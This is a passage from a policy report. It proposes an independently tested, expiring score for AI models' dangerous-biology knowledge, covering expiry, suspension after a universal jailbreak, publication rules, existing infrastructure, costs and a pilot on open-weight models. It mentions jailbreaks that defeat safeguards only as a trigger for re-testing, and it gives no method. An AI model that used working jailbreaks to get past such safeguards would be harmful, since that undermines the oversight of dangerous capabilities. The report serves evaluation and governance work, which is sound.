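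The score would expire after six months, or sooner if the developer changed the weights, loosened the safeguards or added important tools. A newly discovered universal jailbreak would suspend the with-safeguards score until a laboratory had tested the fix. A yearly cycle like the one in Illinois would be too slow, because new versions can appear within months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and Gray Swan had results for Fable 5.2 before the end of the year.

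The institutes would publish:

- both scores, each laboratory's results and the margins of error
- the exact version, deployment configuration and harness
- the access and number of days that the laboratories had
- the laboratories' ties to developers
- the outcome of any appeal, the reason for any missing result and the expiry date

They would keep the questions and the working jailbreaks secret. A developer that refused a test would get a clearly labelled worst-case score.

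#### What exists and what it might cost

| Part | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | SecureBio's virology test | A second bank by a separate team |
| Holders | Government institutes with secure facilities | An agreement to hold tests for every developer |
| Laboratories | SecureBio and a few others | Formal accreditation and assignment by lot |
| Cross-checks | Joint exercises on maths, hacking and agents | One on dangerous biology questions |
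| Access | EU powers, and voluntary agreements elsewhere | Equal access to every leading model |
| Funding | Grants, taxes and payments from developers | A common fund |
| Appeals and expiry | California's planned rules for suspending verifiers | Rules for individual scores |
| Publication | System cards, reporting standards and Illinois's machine-readable summaries | One agreed format |

The EU's Code of Practice and AEF-1 both suggest at least 20 business days for testing. With ten more for the developer's review, a score would take about six weeks from the day the laboratories got access. They could do much of the work on an early version of the model, so a release wouldn't have to wait the full six weeks.

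There is no public estimate of what such a score would cost. The nearest comparisons are METR's $400,000 in computing for one investigation, the $5 million to $10 million a year that California expected to spend on an auditor registry, and the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest. None of these includes the cost of having virologists write and guard two banks of questions. A levy wouldn't be a new idea, since an earlier version of the Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, divided the state's costs among the large developers.

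The institutes could hold a first round without new laws or anyone's permission by testing only open-weight models. They would need one bank of questions, two or three laboratories and perhaps five models of different strengths. The round would give the first estimate of $s_R$ for a test on dangerous biology. If the limit were two or three points, a common score could separate many of the models that a regulator has to compare. If it were ten, most of the leading models would be tied, and the institutes would have to find out why their laboratories disagreed before publishing any ranking.
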